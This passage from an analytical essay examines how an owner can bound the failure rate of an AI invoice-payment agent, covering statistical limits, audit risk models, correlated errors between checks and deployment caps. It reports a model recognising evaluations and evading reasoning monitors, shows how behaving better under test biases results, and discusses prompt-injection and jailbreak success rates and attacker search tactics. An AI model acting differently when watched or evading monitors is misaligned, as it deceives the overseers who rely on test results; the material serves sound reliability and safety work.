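If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, being tested is itself a condition, present in every test case and absent from ordinary use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. A model can notice a test and carry on as usual, so signs of test awareness do not prove that it behaves better in tests.

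If it does behave better, the effect on a measured rate can be large. Let t be the share of test cases that the model recognises, a its failure rate on those, and b its failure rate when it believes the case is real. The test measures

ta + (1 − t)b.

Suppose the invoice agent recognises 95% of test invoices as tests, perhaps because the supplier names look invented, and never fails on them, but fails on 1 in 1,000 real invoices. Its expected failure rate in the test is then 1 in 20,000, half the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000, although its real rate is ten times that limit. A test of 29,956 invoices would show no failures 22% of the time. Only the roughly 1,500 invoices that the agent did not recognise as tests provide evidence about real use, and 1,500 invoices without a failure support a limit of only 1 in 500.

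Averaging several tests does not remove the bias caused by a model behaving differently under evaluation, because the errors all make the model look safer. A model that is more careful under evaluation will have a lower failure rate in every test it recognises, and a model that hides dangerous abilities will score lower in every test of those abilities. Many other flaws in tests partly cancel out, as when one set of invoices is too easy and another too hard.

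Tests could also overstate the real failure rate, because a model that believes the money is imaginary may be careless with it. We can't tell from the test results alone which way the bias goes. The bounds for a limited shift don't help either if the model can always tell tests from real use, because real cases then had zero probability in the test and χ² is infinite.

The owner can make tests harder to recognise by using real past invoices, as OpenAI does with conversations. A stronger check is to put known forgeries into the live queue and have a separate program block the payments. Suppose the agent rejects all 300 forgeries in a test but approves 6 of the same 300 in the live queue. If it were equally likely to fail in both settings and the failures were independent, the chance that all six would occur in the live queue is (1/2)^6, or about 1 in 64.

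## Allowing for people who search for failures

A fraudster, unlike a government that introduces a new tax form, is trying to fool the invoice agent and will send more of whatever works. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on the agent and also on who the attackers are, how many attempts they can make and what they learn from each one.

### Error and fraud in an audit

Under the PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2401*, an accidental misstatement is an error and a deliberate one is fraud. A clerk who forgot the signature on 1 in 50 sampled invoices probably forgot it about as often on the rest. A clerk who forged signatures may have picked invoices that nobody was likely to check, and has a reason to hide any forgeries not yet found. An auditor who finds one forgery therefore has little idea how many more there are.

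That is a good reason for the rule in AS 2315 that an irregularity (a deliberate deviation) ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry than an error. The auditor has to consider what else the forger could access and which other documents may be false. When an auditor can't examine an item, for instance because a document is missing, the PCAOB also wants them to consider whether the reason suggests fraud or casts doubt on the managers' integrity.

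Finding no fraud in a random sample is weak evidence that none is being concealed, because the sample may contain no fraud or the auditor may fail to recognise it. Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000,000 invoices are forgeries, perhaps trial runs for a larger fraud, and the owner checks 29,956 invoices at random. The sample has about a 46% chance of including at least one forgery. If the owner recognises only 1 forgery in 10, the chance of catching any falls to about 6%. The PCAOB notes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained to be experts at it, and that people who collude can make false evidence look consistent. It also warns that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud.

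Auditors respond partly by looking where fraud is more likely. They may count cash without notice, or examine accounting entries that involve rarely used accounts, round numbers or people who don't normally make entries. The invoice owner can choose invoices for review in the same way. But a fraudster who learns the selection rule will avoid it, so some checks should be unpredictable.

### The steady and brittle agents under attack

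The steady agent, which can fail on any invoice, and the brittle agent, which always fails on the same few, both have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A fraudster who sends k different invoices to either agent gets at least one wrongful payment with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.0001, that is 9.5% for 1,000 attempts, 50% for 6,931 and 95% for 29,956. The last number also appears in the zero-failure rule, because a fraudster trying random invoices has the same chance of finding a failure as an owner testing them. After the first success, the two agents are very different:

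| | Steady agent | Brittle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrongful payment in 1,000 varied attempts | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Average attempts until the first wrongful payment | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the same invoice works again | 0.01% | 100% |
| Average attempts for 1,000 wrongful payments | 10,000,000 | about 11,000 |

An invoice that makes the brittle agent fail also makes every copy of that agent fail. Most real agents will fall between the steady agent and the brittle one, and a fraudster will look for the invoices most likely to make them fail.

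Attackers who learn from rejections need far fewer attempts. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who can tell when each dial is right needs at most 40 tries. An agent that explains exactly why it rejected an invoice may give a fraudster similar help. Attackers can also pool their efforts. If 1,000 people each try ten invoices, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and anyone who succeeds can tell the rest.

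Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the model, the testers' procedure, the rule for scoring an answer as harmful, the assumed attacker and how testers draw their samples. The rate can therefore change even if the model stays the same.

### Published attack success rates

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The attacker doesn't have to choose a particular victim. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

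The card gives results from two tests by the security firm Gray Swan. One uses known attacks from public competitions in which participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across models, in 37 scenarios. It built the test with AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

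The other test uses an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

VentureBeat reported an earlier set of figures, from Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. They include a test in which the agent worked through a graphical interface, as a person at a computer does. The results below are for models that reason before acting, without safeguards designed specifically for prompt injection:

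| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Success after many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Known attacks | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Automated attacker, coding | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
| Automated attacker, coding | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
| Automated attacker, coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
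| Graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |

The choice of attacker changes which model looks safer. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the known attacks and worse against the automated attacker. This may be partly because the known attacks covered several kinds of task, but Fable 5.1's results on coding alone differ just as sharply between the two kinds of attack. The known attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would succeed about 4% of the time, but the automated attacker succeeded in 78% of scenarios. The extra attempts explain little of the gap, so most of it must come from the attacker's skill, its practice on those scenarios or the scenarios themselves.

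Adding attacks to a test can also change the result for a model that has already been released. When Anthropic released Opus 5, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder. By September the rate was 4.8%, and Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. It had also begun passing some requests to an older model, as its products do, but found that this did not make attacks more successful, so the new attacks and scenarios are the more likely cause.

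The automated attacker's successes clustered in some scenarios. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded in about 24 of 8,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those successes would have come from about 18 scenarios, but they came from only 7. If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have broken practically all scenarios within 30 attempts, but about a fifth of them held for all 200. An owner who sees only the average success rate would miss the few scenarios that an attacker can break repeatedly.

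A failure rate of zero also has to be interpreted in light of how the test was run. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the zero-failure rule supports an upper limit of about 2.3% on the attack success rate in similar scenarios against the same attacker. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. By September, the automated attacker was succeeding against the newer Opus 5 in most of its coding scenarios, probably because the test had become harder rather than because the model had become weaker.

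Anthropic calls the automated test deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually does not know the exact setting in advance, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Programs that check incoming material for hidden instructions reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 to 2.05% of attempts and 18 of 40 scenarios. These results help find weaknesses and compare safeguards, but they are not estimates of how often customers will suffer an attack.

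Companies also test jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone would need about 12 on average to get past Astra and 2.4 to get past Sol. Twelve attempts are easy to make unless the company notices them. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

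People may also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Testers should agree on a definition before the search begins. This is easier for the invoice owner, who can usually find out whether the company owed the money.

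### Why a high success rate may reveal little

If an attack works on nearly every system, its success does not show that a particular system is unsafe. Kaur compares the testing campaign described earlier, in the first row below, with two that succeed about as often against acceptable systems as against unacceptable ones. The rates are illustrations:

| Success against unacceptable systems | Success against acceptable systems | Effect of a success on the odds of unacceptable risk | Effect of a failed campaign |
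|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times higher | 9 times lower |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 times higher | 1.5 times lower |
| 90% | 90% | None | None |

Someone who sees only the 90% in the first column cannot tell these campaigns apart. Five failed campaigns of the middle kind would together lower the odds by a factor of 7.6, which is less than one failed campaign of the first kind would.

Allowing many attempts can have the same effect. Per attempt, the automated attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but after 200 attempts it had broken similar numbers of scenarios, 31 with Fable 5.1 and 27 with Opus 5. If testers allow enough attempts, almost every system fails at least once, and the count of broken scenarios no longer separates good systems from bad ones. An owner should therefore ask for the success rate at several numbers of attempts, including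 the number a real attacker could probably make before someone noticed.

Kaur also warns against treating each attempt in an adaptive campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred inputs, adjusting each one after seeing the last result, has completed one trial. To repeat it, a different tester must start over without the first one's notes. If ten independent campaigns all find no failure, the results support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that such a campaign succeeds less than 26% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 unsuccessful campaigns, which few owners could run if each needs weeks of expert work.

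Even a large set of attacks may not resemble what real attackers do. Kaur found that two widely used sets of harmful requests differed clearly from ordinary users' questions, but could not compare them with real attacks because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more important than enlarging the existing test sets.

### A tolerance based on search, reuse and time to block

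The owner needs a limit that takes account of how an attack unfolds. Four quantities describe it:

- a is the number of attempts that all attackers together make in a day.
- k is the average number of attempts needed to find an invoice that works.
- r is the number of wrongful payments an hour that attackers can obtain by reusing it.
- T is the number of hours from its first reuse until the owner blocks it.

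One discovery leads to r × T wrongful payments. Attackers make a/k discoveries a day on average, so the average number of wrongful payments a day is

(a / k) × r × T.

The event limit applies to r × T. If a fraudster can reuse an invoice 1,000 times an hour, the owner reaches the limit of 1,000 wrongful payments in one hour:

| Reuse per hour | Time until 1,000 wrongful payments |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 hours |
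| 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 6 minutes |
| 41,667, the agent's average hourly volume | 86 seconds |

Making the search harder makes such an event less frequent but no smaller. Suppose fraudsters make 5,000 attempts a day and need 10,000 on average to find an invoice that works, so they find one every two days. If each causes 1,000 wrongful payments, none exceeds the event limit, but the average is 500 payments a day, five times what the owner accepts. The owner could bring the average down to 100 by blocking each invoice within 12 minutes, or by making the agent five times as hard to break. Either way, fraud alone would use up the number of wrongful payments the owner accepts, leaving no room for ordinary mistakes.

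The time to block runs until the owner has dealt with the weakness. If staff block one invoice but the fraudster changes a few words and continues, the event is still going on. The owner can test whether the weakness remains by having someone vary a known failure after staff think they have stopped it.

Search cost also affects whether an attack is worthwhile. If the fraudster keeps $200 from each payment, 1,000 payments bring in $200,000. At $1 an attempt, finding the invoice costs about $10,000. To make the attack unprofitable on average, the owner would have to stop it before the 50th payment, which means within three minutes at 1,000 payments an hour. But some attackers want to cause damage rather than make money, and better tools can reduce the cost of searching. It seems safest to set the event limit as if someone will find a weakness, and to use search cost only when estimating how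 often that will happen.

Attackers can reuse the same failure against all of a vendor's customers. If fraudsters can send an invoice 1,000 times an hour to each of 50 companies, and each company takes an hour to reach its own limit, they could obtain 50,000 wrongful payments in that hour. The companies' total losses therefore depend on how quickly the first victim warns the vendor and the vendor warns the rest.

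### Worst-case guarantees or measured costs

Some people would argue that only a worst-case guarantee counts against an adversary. An average failure rate gives little assurance if the attacker can choose the input. The effort testers needed to find a failure is not a much better measure, because someone more skilled may find the same weakness in an afternoon. A company may also not learn that its estimate was wrong until an attack succeeds. A guarantee that holds for every input would not depend on guesses about the attacker.

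Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for the behaviour of a large language model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An owner who insisted on a guarantee for the model itself could not use an agent that reads anything from outside the company.

Companies find weaknesses, repair them and try to respond quickly. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, searches for new ones with its latest automated attackers, and tries to detect and disrupt misuse after release. Repeating old tests helps confirm that earlier repairs still work. But if a repair only stops the exact input that testers found, the brittle agent will still fail on nearly 1 invoice in 10,000, and the next search will take the attacker about as much effort as the last.

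The owner can still get worst-case guarantees from the ordinary software around the agent. For example, a payment program could refuse to send money to any bank account that staff have not confirmed with the supplier. A forger might then fool the agent with an invoice but could not get money sent to an unconfirmed account, however many times they tried. This check would not stop a confirmed supplier from billing for goods it never delivered, so the owner would still need to know how quickly a supplier could repeat that fraud and how soon staff would notice.

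I think this combination is more defensible than either position alone, if the owner can recover from the losses that occur before the block. A fast response doesn't help when the first success does irreversible harm, such as publishing the company's confidential records. For actions like that, the owner should either require a guarantee from the surrounding software or not give the agent access.

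## Relying on a second check that may share the first one's errors

An owner who cannot make the invoice agent reliable enough can add a second check, such as a clerk, another AI model or an ordinary program. When the agent approves an invoice the company should not pay, the company pays it only if the second check passes it too. If the second check catches nine in ten of these errors, the agent can make 1 wrongful approval in 1,000 and the company still stays within its limit of 1 wrongful payment in 10,000.

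A check that catches nine in ten errors overall may catch a much smaller share of those the agent misses, because an invoice that fools the agent may also fool the check.

### The audit risk model

Auditors have long traded one check against another. An appendix to AS 2315, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, describes the trade with a simple model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR, or audit risk, is the chance that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement is still in an account when the auditor has finished. The other terms follow such an error through the checks:

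| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IR, inherent risk | How likely the error is to occur if the company has no controls |
| CR, control risk | The chance that the company's controls miss it |
| AP | The chance that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's costs with last year's, and other relevant tests also miss it |
| TD | The chance that the auditor's detailed test of a sample misses it as well |

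The auditor chooses an acceptable AR, judges the first three risks and works out how large TD can be. The PCAOB's table does this for an AR of 5% and an IR of 100%. Here are some of its results, with the number of clean items that the zero-failure rule would then require at a tolerable rate of 5%:

| Control risk | AP | Largest acceptable TD | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
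| 50% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 14 |

An auditor who assumes the other checks catch nothing can accept only a 5% chance that the sample misses the error. If the auditor puts control risk at 50% and AP at 30%, the acceptable chance rises to 33%, and the sample needs little more than a third as many items. If control risk and AP are both 10%, the earlier checks bring the risk down to 1%, so the auditor may not need the sample.

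The PCAOB warns that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors" that affect the risks. It also calls the risks independent, but its definitions do not need them to be. It defines AP as the risk for errors that the controls have already missed, and TD as the risk for errors that have got past everything else. Multiplying is always correct with figures of that kind:

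P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The product can understate audit risk when an auditor sets AP to the procedures' general miss rate. Suppose the procedures miss 30% of all errors but 50% of those that the controls miss, because both rely on the same purchase records. With control risk at 50% and TD at 33%, the audit risk is about 8%, not the 5% calculated from the general rate. An auditor can multiply general miss rates only if the checks miss errors independently.

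### Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Engineers account for shared failures with the beta factor, β, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures, meaning that the same cause makes several components or checks fail at once.

If each of two checks misses a share p of errors, common causes make both miss βp of them. Each check also misses (1 − β)p for reasons of its own. The share that both miss is therefore about

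βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each check misses 1% of errors (p = 1%) and 10% of those misses have a cause that affects both checks (β = 10%), both checks miss the same error with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 925. Independent checks would both miss only 1 in 10,000.

| β | Errors that both checks miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
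| 46% | 1 in 216 |
| 90% | 1 in 111 |

At β = 10%, common causes account for more than nine-tenths of the joint misses. A third check with the same weakness would reduce the joint miss rate only to 1 in 999, whereas three independent checks would reduce it to 1 in a million.

The scoring table in IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, runs from 0.5% to 5% for programmable logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Of two recent papers, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) quotes the first range as the standard's, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) quotes the second. A worked example in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) uses 10% for pressure transmitters and valves but only 1% to 2% for the logic unit between them.

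An engineer estimates the β-factor in IEC 61508 by answering 37 scored questions on topics such as separate cabling, different design teams and staff training. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, complain that the standard does not say where the scores come from. They propose 33 more questions, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers.

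Using these values for AI models would be a mistake. IEC (2010) presents the method as one for hardware-related failures, and two copies of the same program share all of its design faults. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe nuclear industry guidance that assumes, as a worst case, that a shared software fault disables the entire safety system. They object that this assumption can hide real improvements that digital controls bring. But the assumption does spare engineers from making an estimate that would be hard to support.

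### Why separately written programs fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently would also fail independently, as software engineers had hoped. They used 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. The average program failed on about 700 of a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent.

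Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before: some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they share no code and no authors.

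Suppose 5% of the bad invoices are hard to recognise, and each of two checks misses 20% of those and none of the others. Each check then misses 1% overall. Both checks miss 0.05 × 0.2², or 1 in 500, of the bad invoices, 20 times as many as two independent checks with the same 1% miss rate would miss.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in 1989 that two teams need not find the same inputs hard. If they use deliberately different methods, A and B, each method has its own θ, and

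P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance between two checks' errors can be negative. Suppose check A misses 1.9% of one half of the bad invoices and 0.1% of the other half, and check B does the reverse. Each check misses 1% overall, but both miss only about 1 in 52,600 bad invoices, roughly a fifth of the 1 in 10,000 that two independent checks would both miss.

For the invoice owner, this favours a second check that works differently from the agent. A program that matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record can detect a duplicate however persuasive its wording, but it can't assess whether a consultant did good work. A human clerk may still find the same invoices hard as the agent does, and may go along with the agent's verdict if they see it first. Neither check helps if both it and the agent rely on a purchase order that is wrong.

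### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
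|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An owner who buys from two vendors may therefore still get two very similar checks. Insurers likewise distinguish between concentration and correlation.

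Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

These agreement rates are not beta factors. An invoice check can only approve or reject, so two checks that are both wrong always agree. The owner needs to know how often both are wrong about the same invoice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured something closer to this by having 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

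p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, this is 0.5% if errors are independent and 5% if the better model's errors are all shared.

Pairing models from different families reduced joint errors only slightly, or not at all. With one kind of classifier reading the models' internal activations, the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second classifier exposed only about 40% of the better classifier's mistakes.

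Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a checker. That may not hold for very accurate checks. The readers in their study were wrong so often that about half of the overlap would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. If two checks each miss 1% and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both will miss about 1 in 370, and nearly all of those joint misses come from the correlation. At that error rate, the same fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove more than a quarter of joint misses. But nobody knows whether correlations measured at high error rates carry over to low ones. Qiu's mathematics results, where ρ fell as failures became rarer, suggest that they may not.

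Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judge models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. By the formula for effective sample size, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Chen that the rate at which all models fail at once limits the gain from voting.

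*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and weak models lowered its accuracy. But a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have been right roughly 98% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself, because two of the ten hardest questions depended on a resolution that the models had not received. Missing information can make models fail together, just as a shared misconception can.

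An invoice owner could require all 15 models to agree instead of using a majority vote. This would have stopped nearly every error, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. However, all 15 were right on only 31%, so a person would have had to check about two-thirds of the questions.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade how independent an audit of an AI agent is. They use three scales from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be for someone to falsify the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The scale for shared components bears most directly on joint misses:

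| Grade | What the auditor shares with the audited system | β | Basis for β | Share of the system's misses the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | 0.90 | Assumed | 9.9% |
| 1 | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | 0.70 | Assumed | 29.0% |
| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most the same cloud | 0.46 | Inferred from Kohli's panel | 50.9% |
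| 3 | No learned component; models from several vendors plus a fixed program, with separate access to the data | 0.05 | Assumed, from the top of an IEC 61508 range | 85.9% |

The last column is calculated from β, assuming that each party misses 10% of faults. Only the value for grade 2 draws on any measurement, and that measurement came from models that were grading text rather than auditing agents. An auditor that keeps its components secret can get at most grade 1.

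Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scales to an imagined agent that checks purchases. An internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reports 60% of the faults that agent finds. The 60% is also an assumption. The second agent finds 9.9% of the faults the audit could in principle detect, so the team reports 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of them. Under other plausible assumptions, the team reports between 2.0% and 15.7%.

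In its worst case, an outside firm that runs the audited system's own model family reports 8.9% of faults. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records reports 51.6%, or 30.6% if the fixed program doesn't help with the hardest faults. The exact figures should not be given much weight, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, but the comparison illustrates that hiring an outside auditor does little about shared errors if the auditor uses the same model.

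We can also infer little about larger panels from data on pairs of checks. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, compared two models that give identical results for pairs. In the first, some faults escape every reviewer, as the beta factor assumes. In the second, faults range smoothly from easy to hard to catch, as in Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

| Reviewers | Faults all miss, if some defeat everyone | Faults all miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
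|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Lagos and Ávila find a similar spread in networks of up to 30 components. They set the beta factor for every pair at 20%, but the average number of components that fail together at the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6.0 across six failure models. An owner who wants credit for three checks therefore has to measure all three together.

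### Measuring joint misses with known errors

The most direct way to measure how often two checks miss the same error is to test them on errors the owner already knows about. Ghanem and Al-Bander plan to do this with AI auditors by planting faults in test agents and estimating β for each kind of fault.

Suppose the invoice owner mixes 2,000 bad invoices into the queue, with a separate program to block the payments, and has the agent and the second check judge each one without seeing the other's verdict:

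| | Second check rejects | Second check approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rejects | 1,710 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Agent approves | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 1,850 | 150 | 2,000 |

The second check misses 7.5% of all bad invoices but 30% of those the agent approves. Sixty bad invoices get past both, compared with the 15 predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

Comparing what the two checks find in ordinary work is an unreliable substitute for planting errors, because it assumes that the checks miss errors independently. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches. With the figures above, it would estimate the number of errors that both checks missed as 90 × 140 / 1,710, or about 7. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, as the owner fears, the true number could be much higher.

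Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial alternative that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The owner asks each model whether the company should pay an invoice and, separately, whether it should refuse. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, because one of those answers must be wrong. In experiments with text answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test certified between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the set of claims. It cannot find the rest, in which both models are wrong but each model's two answers are consistent.

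Only invoices that the agent wrongly approves count toward the sample for testing the second check. By the zero-failure rule, the check has to catch 29 out of 29 independent wrongful approvals to support a miss rate below 10%, and 299 out of 299 to support one below 1%. An agent at the owner's original limit makes about 300 wrongful approvals in three days, but someone would have to find them among 3 million invoices. The owner could plant invoices that should be rejected, but if the agent approves one in ten of these, about 3,000 are needed to test for a miss rate below 1%. Many variants of one forgery would count as far fewer independent errors.

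Planted errors also cover only the kinds the owner thought of. It helps to add past wrongful payments that came to light through complaints or bank reports, though these leave out errors nobody noticed. The proportion of planted errors matters for human reviewers, because a clerk who finds something wrong with one invoice in ten may stay more alert than one who finds something once a month.

### How much credit to give

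Once the owner has measured the second check on the agent's errors, the tolerable rate for the agent is

overall tolerable rate / second check's miss rate on the agent's errors.

It is more cautious to use an upper limit on the miss rate as the denominator. For 60 misses in 200, the 95% upper limit is about 36% if the cases are independent, so the agent can be allowed 1 wrongful approval in about 3,600 invoices instead of 1 in 10,000. An owner who used the overall miss rate of 7.5% would allow 1 in 750. At that rate, about 400 wrongful payments a day would get past both checks, four times what the owner accepts.

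A single figure is still not enough for the event limit, because one cause produces all the errors in an event. The credit should depend on the cause:

| Cause of the agent's errors | Share the second check also approves | Wrongful approvals in one event that lead to 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Misread layout | 5% | 20,000 |
| Persuasive forged wording | 60% | about 1,670 |
| Wrong price in records that both use | 100% | 1,000 |

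For the wrong price, the second check earns no credit at all, however well it does on average.

A check can also stop errors only in the invoices reviewed before payment. If clerks review 5% of approvals before payment and catch 90% of the errors among them, they stop 4.5% of wrongful approvals. The agent's tolerable error rate then rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,550, so having a person "in the loop" in this sense is hardly a reason to accept a less reliable agent.

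False alarms are a drawback of a second check. If it wrongly stops 1% of good invoices, staff have about 10,000 more to examine each day. If it also misses every error the agent misses, the company makes just as many wrongful payments but fewer payments in total, so its payment error rate rises.

An owner who doesn't need to know how much the agent and the second check each contribute can test them as one system. Auditors do the same under AS 2315 when a risk depends on several controls working together. They treat the controls as a single procedure and evaluate deviations on that basis. To test the pair this way, the owner would need 29,956 independent invoices with no wrongful payment after both checks, but would not have to estimate β. The result applies only to that pair, so if the vendor of the second check moves it to the agent's model family, the owner has to test the pair again, even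 though the agent has not changed.

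## Watching the deployed system and acting on the first failures

Good estimates of how often an agent has bad days can take years to get, and the invoice agent has to start work before then. Its owner should therefore limit how much an unexpected failure can cost and look for shared causes of errors from the first day.

### Capping the volume

The owner can recover from 1,000 wrongful payments in a day. If a bad day could make 5% of the agent's decisions fail, the most it should handle is

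1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 invoices a day.

If one cause could make every decision fail, the cap is 1,000. (A cap of 18,000 would leave a margin for chance.) Staff handle the remaining invoices.

This calculation requires only the worst share of decisions that could fail together, not the intraclass correlation or the frequency of bad days. An owner with no evidence for a 5% share should start with a cap of 1,000 invoices. Ordinary software outside the agent should enforce the cap across all copies combined, since a hundred copies with a cap of 1,000 each could approve 100,000 invoices.

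The owner can allow more volume if someone can stop the agent before the day is over:

| Invoices a day | Time to 1,000 wrongful payments if 5% fail | If all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 days | 24 hours |
| 20,000 | 24 hours | 72 minutes |
| 100,000 | 4.8 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 29 minutes | 86 seconds |

Someone has to notice the problem within that time. If staff review a random 0.3% of approvals as the agent makes them, the chance of reviewing at least one of the first 1,000 wrongful payments is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. Because the selection is random, this holds at any failure rate and however the failures cluster. To have the same chance of catching one of the first 500, which leaves time to act, staff must review 0.6% of approvals, or 6,000 invoices a day at full volume. Reviewers also have to recognise the wrongful payments. If the owner learns of errors only when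 suppliers complain weeks later, the owner can't meet any of the times in the table.

### Raising the cap in stages

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 invoices a day for five days without a failure. Those 100,000 invoices are more than three times what the zero-failure rule requires for the limit on the average failure rate. But five clean days don't justify a higher cap, because at 95% confidence we can rule out only a bad-day rate above 45%.

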